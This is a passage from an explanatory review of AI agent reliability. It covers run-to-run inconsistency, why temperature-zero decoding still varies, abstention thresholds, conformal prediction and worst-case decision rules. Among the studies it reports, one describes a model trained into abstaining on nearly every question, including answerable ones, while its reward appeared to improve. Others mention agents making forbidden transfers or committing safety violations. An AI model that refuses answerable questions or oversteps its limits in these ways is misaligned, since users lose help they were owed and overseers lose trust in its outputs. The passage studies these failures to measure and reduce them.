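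*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that operate a desktop computer. One strong agent, Agent S3 running on GPT-5, succeeded in all ten attempts on about 36% of tasks (pass^10) and in at least one of ten on about 78% (pass@10). It therefore failed every attempt on about 22% of tasks and had mixed results on the remaining 42%. With a perfect checker, retrying up to ten times could raise its success rate to about 78%. Without a checker, a user who runs a task once can't tell whether the run succeeded.

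Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as research that combines web pages and files. From τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, they used only the 26 of 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero unless it used a reasoning model, which doesn't let users set the temperature.

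They give each task a consistency score of $1 - 4s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of its runs that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the score measures only repeatability. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. With only five runs, the score is slightly too high on average, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

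Consistency was low across all 15 models, and newer models weren't reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The agents mostly chose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. They handled simulated faults such as a failed web request well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. An overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, improved moderately over 24 months on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

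These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, and could differ for other kinds of work. But the gap between accuracy and consistency appears in every study here, including those with recent models.

### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

A temperature of zero means greedy decoding, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed answer. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings meant to remove all randomness, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

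The cause starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a computer that repeats exactly the same operations gets the same result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this by multiplying the same two matrices on a graphics processor 1,000 times and getting identical results. The operations change because a server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is,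 and according to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, this is the main reason nearly all such services give varying outputs.

A tiny rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the text that follows may change too.

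Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens. They ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 changes occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, and running the text alone a second time produced no changes. At a rate of 0.19%, a 300-token answer has a 43% chance of at least one change.

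Such changes can spread further when a model reasons at length. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%. Reasoning models' outputs diverged within about the first 100 tokens on nearly every problem.

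Engineers can prevent this by making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Reported slowdowns range from about 20% for matrix multiplication to a system that takes twice as long. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty removed every change in their test by storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, but this needs roughly twice the memory and computation. They also trained models to leave a wider gap between the top two tokens, which reduced the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

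Anyone who checks for this problem has to test several text lengths and batch sizes. One model gave identical results at every batch size when the text was 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, more than half of the measured score gaps changed in batches of 8 and 16.

### Is exact repeatability worth having?

Joshi and colleagues argue that producing exactly the same text each time is the wrong goal for most uses. They distinguish it from two other kinds of stability: producing different texts in stable proportions, and keeping the meaning the same while the wording varies. They accept that exact repetition is valuable for finding bugs, comparing software versions and some audits, but they object to making it the standard for deployment and testing because a single fixed run can hide rare and dangerous outputs.

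A system that samples has to be tested with many draws per prompt. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 draws, ten test draws will reveal it only 1% of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 draws without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If the deployed system really is deterministic, the dangerous answer will never appear for that exact prompt, but it may appear whenever a user changes a word. Testers then have to vary the prompts instead of repeating the draws. Joshi and colleagues add that once an attacker finds a prompt that breaks a deterministic system, that prompt works every time.

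Their evidence that randomness makes models more robust is weaker. They reworded questions from four older language tests and compared greedy decoding with sampling. Claude kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with sampling and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. But the sampling method took a majority vote over ten draws, while greedy decoding had one attempt. Taking a majority vote is a way of committing to an answer, so the result supports using several draws to reach a decision but is little evidence for giving users a single random draw.

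Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested deterministic agents by setting the temperature to zero and using processing that doesn't depend on the batch. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one agent and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. Removing the randomness fixes each model to one course of action, which may be a bad one. Small changes in the environment can still disrupt that course of action. When the researchers changed only the desktop's appearance, the share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

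Clearer instructions helped more consistently. With GPT-5, stating exactly what counted as success raised the figure from 45.4% to 57.6%, slightly more than the 55.7% from allowing up to five plain retries. Retries with feedback on what had gone wrong reached 63.2%. The researchers wrote the clearer instructions with help from the benchmark's scoring code, which ordinary users don't have. Still, the improvement implies that some of the variation came from doubt about what the user wanted. An agent can resolve such doubt by asking the user, but if it samples or commits without asking, it is only guessing.

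A model's medical orders can vary between runs even when its final score does not. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, running each task five times on identical inputs. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. In 28, it recorded different codes, doses or measured values across runs. The benchmark still marked all five runs as failures for 22 of the 43 tasks.

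Lowering the temperature to 0.05 made the orders more consistent but not much better. With Qwen3-4B, the number of tasks with varying orders fell from ten to three out of 20, while the average pass rate rose only from 30% to 31%. Models this inaccurate aren't fit for hospital use, and larger ones may vary less, but the experiment shows that repeatable orders aren't necessarily correct.

### Unequal errors and the choice not to answer

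Some errors do far more harm than others, and the rule for choosing an output has to reflect this. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a serious infection. Leaving an infection untreated causes 100 units of harm, and a course of antibiotics causes 2, whether or not the patient needs it. The expected harm is therefore 2 with treatment and 10 without, so a risk-minimising rule treats every such patient. A mode-seeking rule picks the likelier diagnosis, no infection, and treats none of them. A system that samples the diagnosis treats 10% of them, with an expected harm of 9.2 per patient.

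Often the best choice is to give no answer, or to *defer* by passing the case to a person. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is Chow's rule. With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. It needs to be 80% sure with $\lambda = 4$ and 99% sure with $\lambda = 99$.

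Sampling can make answering worse than abstaining, even when always giving the most likely answer would be better than abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda = 4$ points, and abstaining scores 0. If answer A has an 85% chance of being right and B has a 15% chance, always giving A earns 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 points on average. Sampling A and B with those probabilities gives the right answer only 74.5% of the time and loses 0.275 points on average.

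Abstaining can do harm, as when an emergency can't wait for a specialist. If abstaining loses $d$ points, the threshold for answering drops to $(\lambda - d)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4$ and $d = 1$, the model should answer when it is at least 60% sure.

All of this depends on $p$ being accurate. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical code-reviewing agent that is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. At $\lambda = 4$, it would pass the threshold and lose an average of 1.25 points per answer. They found that *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its reports still can't help anyone decide which tasks to defer. For that, an agent must report higher confidence when it succeeds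 than when it fails. In their tests, this ability had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

Developers could train abstention by using the points as a reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. In the paper's setting, the training questions are hard enough on average that answering all of them loses points. The penalties on hard questions make the model less likely to answer any question, including easy ones. If $\pi$ is the probability of answering, the gradients from the reward and from the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards the reference model, are both multiplied by $\pi(1-\pi)$. As $\pi$ approaches zero, both gradients vanish, and the model gets stuck abstaining on nearly every question. Training can still appear to be working, because the average reward rises from a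 negative number towards zero.

The researchers reproduced this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a set of questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

GRPO, the reward-training algorithm introduced earlier, causes another problem by rescaling rewards within each group of draws. Once the model rarely answers, a wrong answer counts the same whether the designer set the penalty at 1 or at 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the intended threshold was 82%.

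Che and colleagues instead train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, with one reward for correct answers and another for accurate confidence. The system applies Chow's threshold only when it is in use. With the small model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they chose training questions that meet the conditions for collapse, and other researchers have successfully trained models to abstain with a penalty of 1. Applying the threshold after training also lets a clinic and a quiz app use the same model with different thresholds.

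### Sets of plausible answers

Between one answer and none, a system can return a short list. *Conformal prediction* is a method for making the list long enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The developer collects cases with known answers and records the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each. The developer then finds a cutoff $t$ that about 95% of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for the limited number of cases. For a new case $x$, the system lists every answer $\omega$ that meets the cutoff:

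$$C(x) = \{\omega : p(\omega \mid x) \ge t\}$$

The right answer will then be on the list at least 95% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model produces longer lists. A hospital could let the system act when the list has one entry and call a doctor when it has several.

The guarantee is an average over cases. A system could meet it while omitting the right diagnosis for every patient with a rare illness, provided those patients make up no more than 5% of cases. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones and that each has a single right answer. Daheim and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* that the last assumption fails for many judgements, such as the score a paper deserves in peer review. A modified method uses several people's labels for each case, but its formal guarantee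 is weaker. At a nominal 95%, it guarantees only 90%, although the observed rate is often close to 95%.

### Planning for the worst case

A cautious system might apply the minimax rule from game theory to this list, choosing the output with the highest worst-case utility:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \min_{\omega \in C(x)} u(y, \omega)$$

Suppose a tutoring model is unsure which teaching strategy suits a student who has made a mistake. The utilities in this table are invented.

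| Reply | Guiding question is best (60%) | Pointing out the error is best (35%) | General encouragement is best (5%) | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What does the 6 stand for?" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| "Good effort. Check your work." | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

Expected utility favours the specific question. The worst-case rule favours the bland reply, because it gives the unlikely third strategy as much influence as the other two. If the cutoff were high enough to exclude that strategy, the worst-case rule would also favour the specific question.

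Daheim and Gurevych found this effect in real outputs. They drew 32 replies from a tutoring model for each dialogue and used a second model to estimate which strategy was best. That estimate was right only 47.3% of the time, so the conformal lists contained 77% of the possible strategies on average. A separate reward model gave replies chosen by a random draw a score of 0.858, compared with 0.892 for the expected-utility rule and 0.809 for the worst-case rule. The lists often included giving generic replies and telling the student the solution, so the worst-case rule picked replies that suited those strategies.

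In a second task, the models wrote reviews of scientific papers and the unknown was the paper's score. The expected-utility rule beat random draws with all three models tested. The worst-case rule usually helped too, though less, and with one model it scored highest on some qualities. But it lowered the rating for how easily authors could act on the review from 1.48 to 1.35 on a scale of 1 to 4. With one of the models, increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 192 improved the expected-utility rule's choices and worsened the worst-case rule's, perhaps because a larger pool contains more replies bland enough to be safe whatever the paper's score.

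One model chose the replies and a different one scored them, which reduces the metric bias described earlier, but no students or authors took part. The results favour expected utility when nothing disastrous can happen and the list of possibilities is long.

A rule that considers only the worst case on a conformal list can also miss the outcome that matters most. If a drug has a 0.1% chance of a fatal interaction, a 95% list will usually leave it out, and the rule will ignore it. An expected-loss rule that assigns the death a loss of 10,000 units still adds 10 units to the drug's expected loss. When nobody can estimate the probability, a fixed prohibition is safer than either calculation.

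### Limits outside the model

Some uses require error rates too low to confirm by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the earlier calculation, a tester would need about three billion hours without such an error to show that a system meets it. In such cases, the designer has to limit the harm an error can do.

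*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a controlled process doesn't need every model call to be deterministic, as long as the variation can't reach its official records unchecked. For example, a hospital could let a model word its notes differently each time while ordinary software rejects any dose above a fixed maximum. The software must also report accurately what happened. In the MedAgentBench experiments, the benchmark returned success messages to the agent for some orders sent to an address that the record server would have rejected.

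Requiring human approval can also limit the harm an agent does. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. This score can still hide a disaster, because an agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with low-severity violations on 4%.

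A fixed limit for each kind of harm avoids the problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately and setting minimum acceptable results before the repeated runs begin. A bank that follows this advice would refuse to deploy an agent that makes forbidden transfers too often, however well it does on everything else.
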